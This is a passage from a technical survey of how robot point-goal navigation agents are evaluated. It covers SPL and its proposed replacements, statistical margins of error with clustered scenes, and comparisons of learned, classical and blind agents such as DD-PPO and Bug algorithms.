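In 2018, Anderson and colleagues expected an SPL of 0.5 to be a good result in reasonably complex, unseen buildings, and suggested calibrating each dataset by having people do the task. The next year, Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent that scored 0.948 in hidden test buildings. But 0.5 was an excellent score under the 2020 rules, where the best published result before Partsey and colleagues' work was 0.53.

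Under those rules, 1.0 is out of reach even with a map, so the score of Partsey and colleagues' planner is a more realistic yardstick:

| | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson, planner with map | 98.6% | 84.5% |
| Gibson, learned agent with position sensor | 99.8% | 79.8% |
| Matterport3D, planner with map | 98.7% | 85.4% |
| Matterport3D, learned agent with position sensor | 94.4% | 71.8% |

The agent gets 94% of the planner's SPL in Gibson and 84% in Matterport3D, whose buildings it had not trained on. The planner scores nearly the same in both, so noise alone can't explain why the agent does worse in Matterport3D. The planner fails more often than the learned agent in Gibson, so it is not a strict upper limit.

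### Proposed replacements

Path length is a poor guide to speed when a robot can drive in curves. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, proposed replacing distance with time:

$$\text{SCT} = S\,\frac{T}{\max(C,T)}$$

$C$ is the time the agent took, and $T$ is the shortest time an agent with the same speed limits would need to reach the goal. An agent that takes 80 seconds when 40 would have been enough scores 0.5.

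One study compared an agent that must stop before each turn with agents that can turn while moving, all with the same top speeds. It compared scores only on the 87% of episodes in which every agent succeeded, so that differences in success rate would not affect the results. The stop-and-turn agent had the higher SPL (94.9 against 91.6, on a scale of 100), but the better of the curve-driving agents had a much higher SCT (93.7 against 71.8). In twelve runs on a LoCoBot in an apartment, the curve-driving agent arrived in 48 seconds on average and the stop-and-turn agent in 74, but the slower agent again had a slightly higher SPL because its path was 14 cm shorter.

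SCT is harder to compute. A simulator can usually supply the shortest path directly, but the fastest path depends on the robot's top speed, how quickly it turns and which way it faces at the start. Yokoyama and colleagues had to write a planner that samples positions at random and links them with arcs. The planner only approximates the fastest path, so two groups need the same planner and the same robot model to compare scores. This is probably not worth the trouble for a simulated cylinder with four actions, but time matters more than distance when someone is waiting for a real robot.

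Researchers mainly report collisions separately. *SONG* (2026), a simulation platform for robots that move among people, lists collisions with obstacles and with pedestrians alongside SPL and a time-weighted score. A plain collision rate does not distinguish a brief touch from a long scrape, so *Towards Physically Executable 3D Gaussian for Embodied Navigation* (2025) rates the intensity of contact from 0 to 1 and averages it over the whole episode. In a one-minute episode, contact at full intensity scores 0.02 if it lasts one second and 0.5 if it lasts 30 seconds.

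The most recent objection to SPL is that comparing an agent's path with the shortest path is fair only if the agent knows the goal's location from the start. An agent that must search for an object does not, so Liu and colleagues left SPL out of their main results. In an appendix, they replace the shortest path with the path taken by a program that heads for the edges of the area it has seen until it finds the object. On their main test of unfamiliar object types, this change raises their system's score from 36.5 to 50.7, while its success rate stays at 69.6%.

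Changing the reference did not change the order of the systems in Liu and colleagues' results for six systems on three benchmarks. The new score depends on how good the exploring program is, and an agent that finds a shorter path than the program gets no extra credit.

The objection is even weaker for PointNav, because the agent knows where the goal is and only has to find the route. Wijmans and colleagues' best agent got an SPL of 0.969 on the Gibson validation episodes, so the shortest path was clearly a reasonable standard there. It would be unreasonable in a building with many dead ends, where even a sensible agent has to try several doors.

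### How precise is a success rate?

A test is a sample of the episodes that the evaluator could have drawn. If the episodes are independent, the usual 95% margin of error for a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ episodes is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A success rate of 97% over 1,000 episodes has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. With few episodes, the margin is much wider and the usual formula for it becomes unreliable. Partsey and colleagues' agent succeeded in one of nine trials on a real robot, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 48% for its underlying success rate.

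SPL can be noisy even when the agent behaves almost identically every time. Batra and colleagues describe an agent that always takes nearly the same path but sometimes stops just inside the success zone and sometimes just outside it. If its path efficiency is 0.9 and half of its stops are inside, each episode scores either 0.9 or 0. The average SPL over 100 episodes then has a margin of about 0.09, while SoftSPL would barely change.

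Episodes are not independent, because many take place in the same building. The version of the Gibson validation set that Datta and colleagues used has 994 episodes in only 14 scenes, or about 71 per scene, so a single doorway that the agent can't get through may cause dozens of failures.

Suppose an agent runs 100 episodes in each of ten scenes and scores 97%, with all 30 failures in one scene. The formula above gives a standard error of 0.5 points, but it doesn't account for the chance that another ten scenes might include none that hard, or three. Treating each scene's success rate as a single observation gives a standard error of 3 points.

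A common correction multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of episodes per scene and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes in the same scene. With a success rate of 97% and a correlation of 0.05, which is only an illustration, the margins are:

| Scenes | Episodes | Margin if independent | Margin with correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | ±1.1 | ±2.6 |
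| 10 | 10,000 | ±0.3 | ±2.4 |
| 100 | 1,000 | ±1.1 | ±1.3 |

Running ten times as many episodes in the same buildings barely narrows the margin of error, but spreading the original thousand episodes over more buildings halves it. An evaluator who can't get more buildings can at least report the success rate for each building, or estimate the margin by repeatedly resampling whole buildings instead of single episodes.

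Published margins often leave out this correlation. Yokoyama and colleagues report a success rate of 94.16 ± 2.06% on 497 episodes, a margin that exactly matches the formula for independent episodes. But the episodes come from seven scenes, and at the correlation used above, the margin would be about ±4.4%.

When two agents run the same episodes, comparing them episode by episode is more informative than checking whether their margins overlap. Suppose one agent fails 30 of 1,000 episodes and another fails 20. If the second agent's failures are all among the first agent's 30, the second agent did better in ten episodes and worse in none, which is unlikely to be luck. If they failed in entirely different episodes, one did better in 30 and the other in 20, and chance could easily produce that split. Here too, failures clustered in one building should count for less.

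Luck also inflates the score when researchers choose an agent by its results on the test episodes. Yokoyama and colleagues avoided this by splitting the validation scenes in two, choosing each agent's best version on seven scenes and reporting its results on the other seven. Wijmans and colleagues chose the best versions of their agents on the validation set, then also ran them in hidden test buildings. Their agent with the highest SPL dropped from 99.7% success to 98.0%, but another scored 99.6% on both. The drop could come from the selection or from the different buildings, and with so few scenes it is hard to say which.

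### Variation between training runs

These scores describe one trained agent. Training the same network again with the same method produces a different agent, because the initial weights and much of the training process are random. Showing that one training method is better than another therefore requires several training runs of each.

The plus-or-minus figures in PointNav papers usually measure how much a score varies when the same trained agent is tested again, not how much it would vary if the agent were retrained. Wijmans and colleagues got theirs for the validation results by running one trained agent ten times on each episode. Partsey and colleagues averaged four evaluations with different random seeds, keeping the navigation network's weights fixed. Their best agent without a position sensor scored 96.0 ± 0.5%, where the 0.5 reflects changes in the simulator's noise.

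If five training runs give success rates of 93%, 95%, 96%, 97% and 98%, the average is 95.8%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points. A group that trained only once could have published any of these five results, and a rival method at 97% would look better or worse depending on which one it published. Testing the published agent on more episodes would not help, because that doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

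Researchers repeat training so few times mostly because each run takes so much computing. Wijmans and colleagues' full training took 64 graphics processors almost three days, or about 180 processor-days, so five runs would take about 900. They also found that agents reach 90% of their final performance after 100 million steps, which takes one day on eight processors. Many laboratories could do five of these shorter runs, which would give at least a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. Scores would probably vary less among fully trained agents, because they are all close to 100%.

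This matters to anyone who plans to train their own agent, or who wants to know whether a two-point gain came from a new idea or a lucky training run. Someone deciding whether to use a particular agent can mostly ignore it, because the weights they download are the ones that were tested.

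## Comparing a score with simple, classical and blind agents

A PointNav success rate is easier to judge next to the scores of simpler agents on the same episodes. The useful comparisons are with programs that follow a few fixed rules, classical robot software that builds a map and plans a path on it, and learned agents that have no camera. Some of these do much better than expected, and the ranking can change completely when the learned agent trains for longer.

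### Classical and learned agents in 2019

*Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments* (Mishkin, Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2019) compares a classical and a learned agent on the same episodes in MINOS, a simulator that predates Habitat. Both agents received the goal's distance and direction at every step.

The classical agent works in four stages. A program called ORB-SLAM2 estimates the agent's position by matching visual features from one image to the next. The agent then projects the points from its depth camera onto a grid of 10 cm cells and marks a cell as an obstacle if enough points fall into it. A planner finds the shortest path to the goal on this grid, treating unseen cells as free, and corrects the path when a new obstacle appears on the map. Finally, a simple controller turns the agent towards the next stretch of the path and moves it forward.

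The learned agent was a neural network that predicted how each possible action would change the distance and direction to the goal. It saw only its four most recent observations and trained for 5 million steps, or 5.8 days of experience in real time. On 100 episodes in Matterport3D buildings, the two agents had these SPL scores:

| Information available | Classical | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Goal coordinates only | 0.409 | 0.277 |
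| Colour camera | 0.047 | 0.374 |
| Colour and depth cameras | 0.702 | 0.455 |
| Both cameras and exact position | 0.788 | – |
| Both cameras, exact position and a map | 0.851 | – |

The classical agent was far ahead with a depth camera but failed almost completely with colour alone. Without depth, ORB-SLAM2 kept losing track of its position on plain walls and during turns on the spot, so the agent spent its time restarting the program. The learned agent did better without depth, but even with both cameras it was only slightly better than a program that walks straight at the goal (the classical agent in the first row).

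A person also did 43 of the Matterport3D trials with the same actions and small colour images, and reached the goal in 95.3% of them with an SPL of 0.867. The person scored higher than the classical agent with a map, whose controller could not always follow the planned path through narrow spaces.

Mishkin and colleagues suggested two reasons for the learned agent's poor result: it had no proper memory, or it had trained too little. They had tried runs of 8 to 10 million steps without much improvement. Savva and colleagues then tested the second explanation in Habitat. They took over the classical agent with its original settings and trained their own agents, which did have a memory, for 75 million steps. The results on the test episodes were:

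| | Gibson success | Gibson SPL | Matterport3D success | Matterport3D SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3% | 0.02 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Forward only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Goal follower | 23% | 0.23 | 12% | 0.12 |
| Classical, colour and depth | 62% | 0.51 | 47% | 0.39 |
| Learned, blind | 62% | 0.42 | 35% | 0.25 |
| Learned, colour | 64% | 0.46 | 42% | 0.30 |
| Learned, colour and depth | 80% | 0.70 | 53% | 0.42 |
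| Learned, depth | 89% | 0.79 | 69% | 0.54 |

The learned agent with a depth camera started far behind the classical one. It caught up after about 10 million training steps in Gibson buildings and 30 million in Matterport3D, and it kept improving. If Savva and colleagues had stopped at 5 million steps, they would have concluded, as Mishkin's group did, that classical agents perform better.

The comparison was not quite even, because the learned agents had GPS+Compass while the classical agent estimated its position from images. In Mishkin's experiment, exact position raised the classical agent's SPL in Matterport3D by 0.086. A gain of that size would not have closed the gap of 0.15 in Savva's Matterport3D test or the gap of 0.28 in Gibson. However, when the experimenters added moderate noise to the depth images, the classical agent lost only 0.02 SPL, while the learned agent, which had trained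 on clean images, lost 0.13. Savva and colleagues said that they had compared one representative of each approach and made no claim about which is better in principle.

### How DD-PPO works

The learned agents were still improving at 75 million steps. Wijmans and colleagues trained agents for 2.5 billion steps, 500 times as many as in Mishkin's study. At one step per second, that would take 80 years. Their training method is called Decentralized Distributed Proximal Policy Optimization (DD-PPO), and other researchers also use the name for the agents trained with it.

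The last three words of the name refer to an existing algorithm, PPO. The agent first acts for a while with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm estimates the advantage $\hat{A}$, which is how much better things turned out than the agent had predicted. It then adjusts the network to increase

$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

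where $\rho$ is the probability of the action under the adjusted policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps $\rho$ within the given limits. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 and turned out well. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the algorithm gains by raising the probability to 0.6, but nothing by raising it further. This stops one lucky episode from changing the policy too much.

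DD-PPO runs this algorithm on many graphics processors at once. In the main experiments, 64 processors each simulated four agents in different buildings for up to 128 steps. Each processor then calculated a change to its copy of the network, and all of them applied the average change, which kept the copies identical. One round therefore used up to 32,768 steps, and the full training took at least 76,000 rounds. Large buildings take longer to simulate, so once 60% of the processors had finished, the others could stop early. With 128 processors, training ran 107 times as fast as with one.

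The agent itself has no map and no planner. At every step it does the following:

1. An image encoder, which is a convolutional neural network, reduces the 256 × 256 depth image to 2,048 numbers that describe the view.
2. GPS+Compass supplies the current distance $r$ and bearing $\theta$ of the goal. The agent converts them to $(r, \cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, because a bearing jumps from 180 to −180 degrees when the goal passes directly behind the agent, while its sine and cosine change smoothly. In the bedroom example, the input at the start is (5.83, 0.86, 0.51).
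3. A recurrent network called an LSTM receives the view, the goal and the agent's previous action. It combines them with a memory of 512 or 1,024 numbers per layer, which it carries over from the previous step and updates.
4. The network outputs a probability for each of the four actions, and the agent picks one accordingly. It also outputs a prediction of future reward, which only the training algorithm uses.

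DD-PPO rewards each step by the reduction in geodesic distance minus 0.01, as in Savva's experiments, but an agent that reaches the goal receives 2.5 times its SPL for the episode instead of a fixed bonus of 10. In the bedroom example, an agent that takes the 11-metre route in 64 actions receives 11 − 0.64 + 2.5, or about 12.9. One that walks 22 metres in 300 actions receives 11 − 3 + 1.25, or about 9.3. The second agent gets 72% of the first one's reward, compared with 88% under Savva's rule, so DD-PPO gives the agent a stronger incentive to find a short route.

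### Near-perfect scores

The agent with the highest SPL succeeded in 99.7% of the Gibson validation episodes, with an SPL of 0.969, and in 98.0% of the hidden test episodes, with an SPL of 0.948. The paper labels this agent RGB-D, but it uses only depth. Agents with a colour camera improved even more, with their SPL on the validation episodes rising from 0.57 in Savva's experiments to 0.929. The later agents had a larger encoder and more varied training buildings as well as more training steps.

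Wijmans and colleagues called the task essentially "solved" for agents with GPS+Compass. They based this more on SPL than on the success rate. The agent had no map, yet its paths were only 3% to 5% less efficient than the shortest possible ones, which wouldn't allow for many wrong turns or dead ends. They suspected that the agent had learned how homes and offices are usually laid out. They did not extend the claim to agents without a position sensor, whose SPL reached only 0.15 after the same amount of training.

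An average SPL close to 1 can be misleading. On a set of longer episodes, the agent succeeded in 99.5% with an SPL of 0.92, but it took a noticeably longer path than necessary in 54% of them, where its SPL averaged 0.85. In some of these, it took a wrong turn, backtracked and still reached the goal. Several of the rare failures came from flaws in the scans. One building was missing a whole wall, and an agent that went near the hole almost never got away. Other failures involved a few stairs, which GPS+Compass cannot indicate because it reports position in only two dimensions.

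### Hand-written programs with a better map

Gupta's map-and-plan program makes the DD-PPO result look less dramatic. It was not trained to navigate, yet it succeeded in 97.6% of the validation episodes with an SPL of 0.92, and scored 0.89 on the test. The classical agent in Savva's experiments scored only 0.51. One likely reason for the gap is that Gupta's program used the exact GPS+Compass readings, while Savva's agent had to work out its position from images. The finding that learned agents beat classical ones at 75 million steps therefore held for Savva's classical agent, but not for one designed well for this test.

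Training for 2.5 billion steps did not guarantee a clear lead over Gupta's program. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent only in the 72 standard Gibson training buildings, it reached 96.7% success and an SPL of 0.922 on the validation episodes, about the same as the program. Its test SPL of 0.917 was slightly better than the program's. Agents trained in more buildings had a larger lead. DD-PPO's main advantage over the program was in handling collisions, because it steered around obstacles it had not seen without making a long detour to back up.

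An agent can also combine learned parts with a map. Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Explore Using Active Neural SLAM*, trained one network to draw a map from colour images, another to choose distant places to explore, and a third to walk to nearby points. An ordinary planner connected them. For PointNav they replaced the chosen places with the goal coordinates and did no further training. After training on 10 million steps of exploration, the agent succeeded in 95.0% of Gibson validation episodes with an SPL of 0.846, while the best of several agents trained directly on PointNav reached 82.7% and 0.730. The exploration-trained agent won both tracks of the 2019 contest. DD-PPO later scored higher, using 250 times as much experience.

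Hand-written planning does less well in the larger Matterport3D buildings. *Comparison of Model-Free and Model-Based Learning-Informed Planning for PointGoal Navigation* (Li, Debnath and colleagues, 2022) tested a planner that heads for frontiers, the boundaries between mapped free space and unseen space. It assumes that everything beyond a frontier is free and picks the frontier that gives the shortest path to the goal. It succeeded in 75.9% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.601. These figures rose to 87.5% and 0.705 when its map contained no errors, so mapping errors caused much of the shortfall. A DD-PPO agent trained in Matterport3D buildings scored 89.0% and 0.800.

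Li and colleagues then replaced the optimistic assumption with predictions from a neural network. For each frontier, the network estimates the probability $P$ that it leads to the goal, the distance $R_S$ from there to the goal if it does, and the distance $R_E$ wasted on exploring if it does not. With $D$ as the distance to the frontier, the expected cost is

$$D + P\,R_S + (1-P)\,(R_E + \text{cost of trying the next frontier})$$

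Suppose a door is 2 m away and has a 30% chance of leading to the goal, while a corridor is 4 m away and has an 80% chance. The goal is 8 m beyond whichever frontier leads to it. A failed search adds 6 m, and the agent then travels 5 + 8 = 13 m to reach the goal through the other frontier, which is assumed to be the right one. The expected distance is 2 + 2.4 + 0.7 × 19 = 17.7 m for the door and 4 + 6.4 + 0.2 × 19 = 14.2 m for the corridor. The optimistic planner would choose the door, because it ignores the chance of failure and compares 10 m with 12 m. With the error-free map, the predictions raised SPL from 0.705 to 0.747 but barely changed the success rate (88.2%). The network had trained on 230,000 frames, about a ten-thousandth of the number DD-PPO used in its main experiments.

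### Agents that follow simple rules

The three rule-based agents in Savva's table are at the other end of the scale. All of them stop automatically within 20 cm of the goal, so they can't fail by stopping in the wrong place. The random agent chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. The forward-only agent never turns, so it can succeed only if it starts out facing the goal. For a goal 5 m away, it must start within about 2.3 degrees of the right direction, which has a 1.3% chance of happening even with no obstacles.

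The goal follower turns until it faces within 15 degrees of the goal, then moves forward, and repeats this until it arrives or runs out of steps. It can only get past a wall by sliding along it. Its SPL and success rate in Gibson are both 0.23, so its successful paths were almost as short as possible. The episodes it completes need little or no navigation.

Running a goal follower is an easy way to test how hard a set of episodes is. In Mishkin's Matterport3D episodes, a program that walked straight at the goal had an SPL of 0.409, while the goal follower had 0.12 in Savva's. The simulators and routes differed, but much of the gap probably arose because Savva's group had removed most of the nearly straight episodes. If a goal follower succeeds in 40% of the episodes in a new test, a success rate of 50% on that test is unimpressive.

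Mishkin and colleagues argued that a simple program that walks towards the goal should replace the random agent as the baseline. A score far above random may show only that the agent walks towards the goal.

### Agents without a camera

A learned blind agent is a much stronger baseline than any of these rules. After 75 million steps of training, Savva's blind agent succeeded in 62% of the Gibson test episodes, the same rate as the classical agent with two cameras. With DD-PPO's longer training, a blind agent succeeded in 97.3% of the validation episodes with an SPL of 0.729, and in 94.7% of the test episodes with an SPL of 0.676.

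GPS+Compass makes this possible because it also lets the agent detect collisions. After hitting a wall, the agent can turn a little, try again and follow the wall until it finds an opening. The PointNav-v1 rules also help, since the agent slides along obstacles, collisions carry no penalty in themselves, and the 500-action limit leaves plenty of time for detours. Savva and colleagues found that their blind agents hugged walls and collided far more often than agents with a camera.

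Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, studied blind agents in the larger Matterport3D buildings. Their agent succeeded in 95.1% of the 1,008 test episodes with an SPL of 0.629, and it depended on its memory of the episode to do so. The table compares it with other agents on the Matterport3D test:

| Agent | Camera | Success | SPL |
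|---|---|---|---|
| Goal follower | no | 12% | 0.12 |
| Bug agent told which way to turn | no | 100% | 0.460 |
| Learned blind agent (2023) | no | 95.1% | 0.629 |
| Frontier planner | yes | 75.9% | 0.601 |
| DD-PPO, trained in Matterport3D | yes | 89.0% | 0.800 |
| DD-PPO, trained in HM3D | yes | 94.0% | 0.830 |

The blind agent has a higher success rate than every agent with a camera, but its lead over the best of them, which scores 94.0%, is within its margin of error of 1.3 points. Only SPL shows that the camera agents trained with DD-PPO take much shorter paths.

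The second row shows a Bug algorithm, one of a family of insect-inspired methods that Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov described in 1987. The agent receives only its own position and the goal's. It heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall, follows the wall past the obstacle, and then heads for the goal again.

The difficulty is choosing which way to follow the wall. Suppose the bedroom in the running example has a perimeter of 18 m, and the agent hits the wall 2 m to the left of the door. If it goes right, it reaches the door after 2 m, but if it goes left, it follows the wall around the room for 16 m. To find out how well a Bug algorithm could do at best, Wijmans and colleagues gave theirs the correct direction at every wall. It reached the goal every time, but its SPL was only 0.46.

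The learned blind agent got no such help and still took considerably shorter paths. It also follows walls for much of an episode, so it must be doing something more efficient than the Bug agent, perhaps leaving a wall earlier or guessing from the shape of its path so far where a corridor is likely to continue. The Bug agent's perfect success rate is just as informative, because it shows that an agent can succeed in every episode without vision or learning if it gets one hint at each wall.

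### Scores by distance

Most Gibson validation episodes are between 2 and 12 m long. On the shorter routes, a blind agent often only needs to turn towards the goal and walk, so Wijmans and colleagues broke SPL down by geodesic distance from start to goal. For routes of 20 to 25 m, the blind agent's SPL was about 0.3, while the depth agent's was still about 0.95.

Low scores on long routes barely affect the overall average because long routes are rare. If 95% of episodes were short with an SPL of 0.75, and 5% were long with an SPL of 0.3, the average would be 0.73, close to the blind agent's actual score. Raising the SPL on the long routes to 0.95 would add only 0.03 to the average.

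The breakdown also gives evidence about why the depth agent does so well. If it relied mainly on knowledge of typical building layouts, a blind agent could learn much of that knowledge and should keep up on long routes. It doesn't, so Wijmans and colleagues concluded that typical layouts partly explain the scores on short routes, but that the agent depends overwhelmingly on its depth camera on long ones. They called this an imperfect test. A camera could also help the agent recognise which kind of layout it is in, which makes it hard to separate the effect of sight from that of knowledge about buildings.

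They repeated the analysis on two sets of episodes from Chaplot's group, one with longer routes and one with routes around more obstacles, and found similar trends in both. Episodes like these are a better test of whether an agent uses its camera than another thousand ordinary ones. The depth agent was weakest on routes where the walking distance is much longer than the straight line. It usually reached the goal on these routes, but often by a long path.

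An evaluator can produce the same breakdown from any test by recording each episode's starting distance, but success rates for small groups are imprecise. If only 30 episodes are longer than 20 m and the agent succeeds in 90% of them, the margin of error is about 11 points.

### What a 97% success rate can mean

Suppose a paper reports that a new agent succeeds in 97% of the Gibson validation episodes under v1 rules, and gives no other figures. Three very different agents match that description:

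| Agent | Camera | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO without a camera | none | 97.3% | 0.729 |
| Gupta's map-and-plan program | depth | 97.6% | 0.92 |
| DD-PPO trained in 72 buildings | depth | 96.7% | 0.922 |

The success rates differ by less than a percentage point, which is within the margin of error for a test of a thousand episodes. A 97% success rate therefore doesn't show whether an agent can see or has learned anything. SPL separates the blind agent from the other two, but it doesn't distinguish the learned agent from the hand-written program.

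A low SPL does not prove that an agent is blind, either, because an agent with a camera that explores several rooms before finding the right door could also score 0.73. An agent may also gain very little from its camera. In Savva's Gibson test, colour raised SPL from 0.42 to 0.46, a gain smaller than the standard error of 0.055 for the colour agents across five training runs. After 800 million steps the gap was still only 0.06. In the DD-PPO experiments it was 0.20 on the validation episodes, so the colour images contained useful information that the earlier agents did not use.

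To measure how much vision contributes, an evaluator has to train two agents that differ only in whether they have a camera, and run both on the same episodes. Savva's experiment comes closest. Within each collection, the agents trained by the same method, in the same buildings and for the same number of steps, and each result rests on five training runs. A depth camera added 27 points of success and 0.37 SPL in Gibson, but these agents had not finished learning. In the DD-PPO experiments, where agents trained for much longer, the depth camera added only 2.4 points of success on the validation episodes and 0.24 SPL. With enough training, the blind agent reached the goal nearly as often as the agent with a camera, but by less direct routes. The DD-PPO comparison is slightly less controlled, because the researchers chose the encoder and the training buildings to suit the camera.

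The agents in the 2023 comparison of 95.1% with 94.0% differed in more than vision. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had trained the depth agent for an earlier study in HM3D, which has 800 training buildings according to *Learning Navigational Visual Representations with Semantic Map Supervision* (2023). The blind agent had trained in 483 buildings from Gibson and Matterport3D. It was also allowed 2,000 actions per episode, four times the usual limit, and had an extra input that showed when it was within half a metre of the goal, because it did not learn to stop reliably without one. These differences don't weaken the finding that a blind agent can succeed 95% of the time, but they make it impossible to say what a camera would have added.

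Covering a trained agent's camera shows how much that agent depends on images. It can't replace training a blind agent, because it tends to exaggerate how much the task requires images. The trained agent has never had to navigate without them, so it may fail even on routes that a blind agent handles easily.

Once a blind agent's score is available, a simple way to use it is to ask how much of the distance between the blind score and a perfect one the new agent covers:

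$$\frac{\text{SPL}_{\text{agent}} - \text{SPL}_{\text{blind}}}{1 - \text{SPL}_{\text{blind}}}$$

For the DD-PPO agents on the validation episodes, this gives 0.89 with depth and 0.74 with colour. For Savva's agents in Gibson, it gives 0.64 with depth and only 0.07 with colour, although the colour agent's SPL of 0.46 might have looked respectable on its own.

An agent's score has to be compared with a blind agent's score on the same test. *NavOL*, for example, counts getting stuck after a collision as a failure, so an agent that finds its way by bumping into walls would probably do much worse there than in Habitat. A 97% success rate under those rules would be stronger evidence that the agent uses vision than the same rate in Habitat, but measuring how much stronger would require a blind agent trained and tested on the same robot.

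## What success in unseen buildings shows

PointNav researchers normally test agents in unseen buildings, so a high score can't come from a memorised floor plan. What else the score shows depends on how much the test buildings differ from the training buildings.

### What the agent may know beforehand

Anderson and colleagues distinguished several amounts of experience that an agent might have of a test building before the episode begins:

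| Prior exposure | What the agent can draw on |
|---|---|
| None | only what it senses during the episode |
| Recorded tour | a recording of someone else's walk through the building, the same for every agent |
| Limited exploration | its own exploration, up to a fixed distance |
| Extensive training | days or weeks of practice in the test building |

The group accepted that extensive training in the test building may be justified, such as for a robot that will work in one house for years. But it wanted every paper to state the amount of training, because the same success rate means something different depending on that amount. A limit on exploration distance also lets an evaluator measure how much exploration helps, by testing an agent after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 metres. The Habitat contests allowed no prior exposure to the test buildings.

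In a 2023 study, Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in a single building and gave it coordinates fixed to that building, so a given pair of numbers always meant the same spot. The agent could then learn the right action for each spot and goal. They repeated this in three buildings, and the average SPL in training was 0.99. The agent reached the goal in 100% of episodes in the building it trained in and in 0% elsewhere. Even the goal follower, which just turns towards the goal and walks, succeeds in 12% of Matterport3D test episodes, so the agent seems to have learned nothing that works in other buildings.

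Ordinary PointNav measures coordinates from the agent's starting position and heading in each episode. A blind agent therefore can't tell which training building it is in, or where in the building it is, so it has to learn methods that work anywhere, such as following walls. The experiment changed both the number of buildings and the coordinates, so it doesn't show which change matters more. Resetting the coordinates each episode does less to prevent an agent with a camera from relying on memorised layouts, because it might recognise a training building by sight.

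Whether a building is unseen depends on the agent as well as the test set. Wijmans and colleagues trained some of their DD-PPO agents in all 90 Matterport3D scenes, including the official validation and test scenes, because they planned to test only in Gibson. Anyone who downloads one of these agents and runs it on the Matterport3D test episodes is testing it in buildings it was trained in.

When a paper reports that an agent generalises to new scenes, "new scenes" may mean new buildings from the same collection, buildings from another collection, or new conditions such as a dirty lens or a slippery floor. An agent can do well at one of these and badly at the others.

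### New buildings from the same collection

The number of training buildings has a clear effect on the score. In the DD-PPO experiments, these three agents had the same network design and differed in their training buildings:

| Training buildings | Number | Validation success | Validation SPL | Test success | Test SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality Gibson scans | 72 | 96.7% | 0.922 | 97.0% | 0.917 |
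| The same plus Matterport3D | 162 | 99.6% | 0.956 | 99.6% | 0.941 |
| Gibson, including poorer scans | 332 | 99.4% | 0.956 | 98.2% | 0.944 |

All the validation and test buildings are good Gibson scans. Adding training buildings cut failures from 33 to about 5 per thousand validation episodes. Successful paths became only slightly more efficient (SPL divided by success rate rose from 0.953 to about 0.96), so most of the gain in SPL came from fewer failures. A better image encoder and a larger memory raised SPL by another 0.013, much less than the 0.034 from the extra buildings.

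Wijmans and colleagues did not know beforehand whether scans with large holes and bad textures would help or hurt. They suggest that mixing good and poor scans makes the agent's visual processing more robust. That may be right, but the agent also trained in 260 more buildings, which could explain the gain even if the defects did not help. Training on equal numbers of good and poor scans would separate the two explanations.

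Ramakrishnan and colleagues looked for properties of a training collection that go with a high score. Total walkable area correlated with validation SPL at 0.82 to 0.97, depending on the camera and the test buildings. The share of views with visible defects correlated at only −0.29 to 0.30, and the realism of the images mattered little. This suggests that quantity matters more than scan quality, but the comparison covers only four training collections, and with four data points, chance alone produces a correlation of 0.9 or stronger about one time in ten.

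A recent drone benchmark, *AirPlayground*, measures more directly how much unfamiliar scenes lower success rates. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on point-goal flights in 16 of the benchmark's 70 training scenes and in 16 unseen ones. Both groups include scans of rooms, streets, and parks or gardens. A flight succeeds if the drone comes within 45 cm of the goal without hitting anything or leaving the permitted area.

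All seven models had lower success rates in the unseen scenes, by 6 to 13 percentage points. NWM, which predicts future camera views, was the best model in the training scenes but fell from 50.0% to 38.6%. OmniVLA, which combines vision, language and action in one model, fell from 47.5% to 40.5% and ranked first in the unseen scenes. Comparing the two sets of rates shows that unfamiliarity accounts for only a small part of the failures, since even the best model failed half of its flights in scenes where it had trained.

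Zhang and colleagues also trained one model, ACT, on flights from 5, 15, 35 and 70 scenes, with three training runs for each number of scenes. ACT learns by imitating recorded flights. Between 5 and 70 scenes, its median success rate rose from 16.8% to 29.4% in unseen scenes and from 30.6% to 41.2% in familiar ones. The gap narrowed only from 13.8 to 11.8 percentage points, so most of the gain in unseen scenes also appeared in familiar ones. The improvement may come from the number of flights as much as from the variety of scenes, because each scene came with 900 flights and the total grew from 4,500 to 63,000.

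### Buildings from another collection

Buildings from another collection can differ in size, furnishing and scan quality. Savva and colleagues trained agents in Gibson or Matterport3D and tested each in both. These are the SPL scores of the agents with a depth camera:

| Trained in | Tested in Gibson | Tested in Matterport3D |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson, depth only | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Matterport3D, depth only | 0.56 | 0.54 |
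| Gibson, colour and depth | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Matterport3D, colour and depth | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The depth-only agent trained in Gibson scores 0.68 in Matterport3D, 0.11 lower than in Gibson. Matterport3D is a harder test, with longer routes, and even the agent trained there scores only 0.54. The drop between test sets therefore combines the effect of moving to another collection with the difficulty of the new test. To isolate the effect of the move, an evaluator should compare the agent with one trained in the destination collection.

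Savva and colleagues suggest that Gibson's shorter routes made training there more effective. An agent that starts out with random actions reaches a nearby goal more often, so it receives its first rewards sooner. If this is the reason, the advantage should disappear with enough training. The advantage did disappear when Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained depth agents for 1.5 billion steps, 20 times as many as in the earlier study. In Matterport3D validation buildings, the agent trained on Matterport3D had an SPL of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for one trained on the high-quality Gibson scans.

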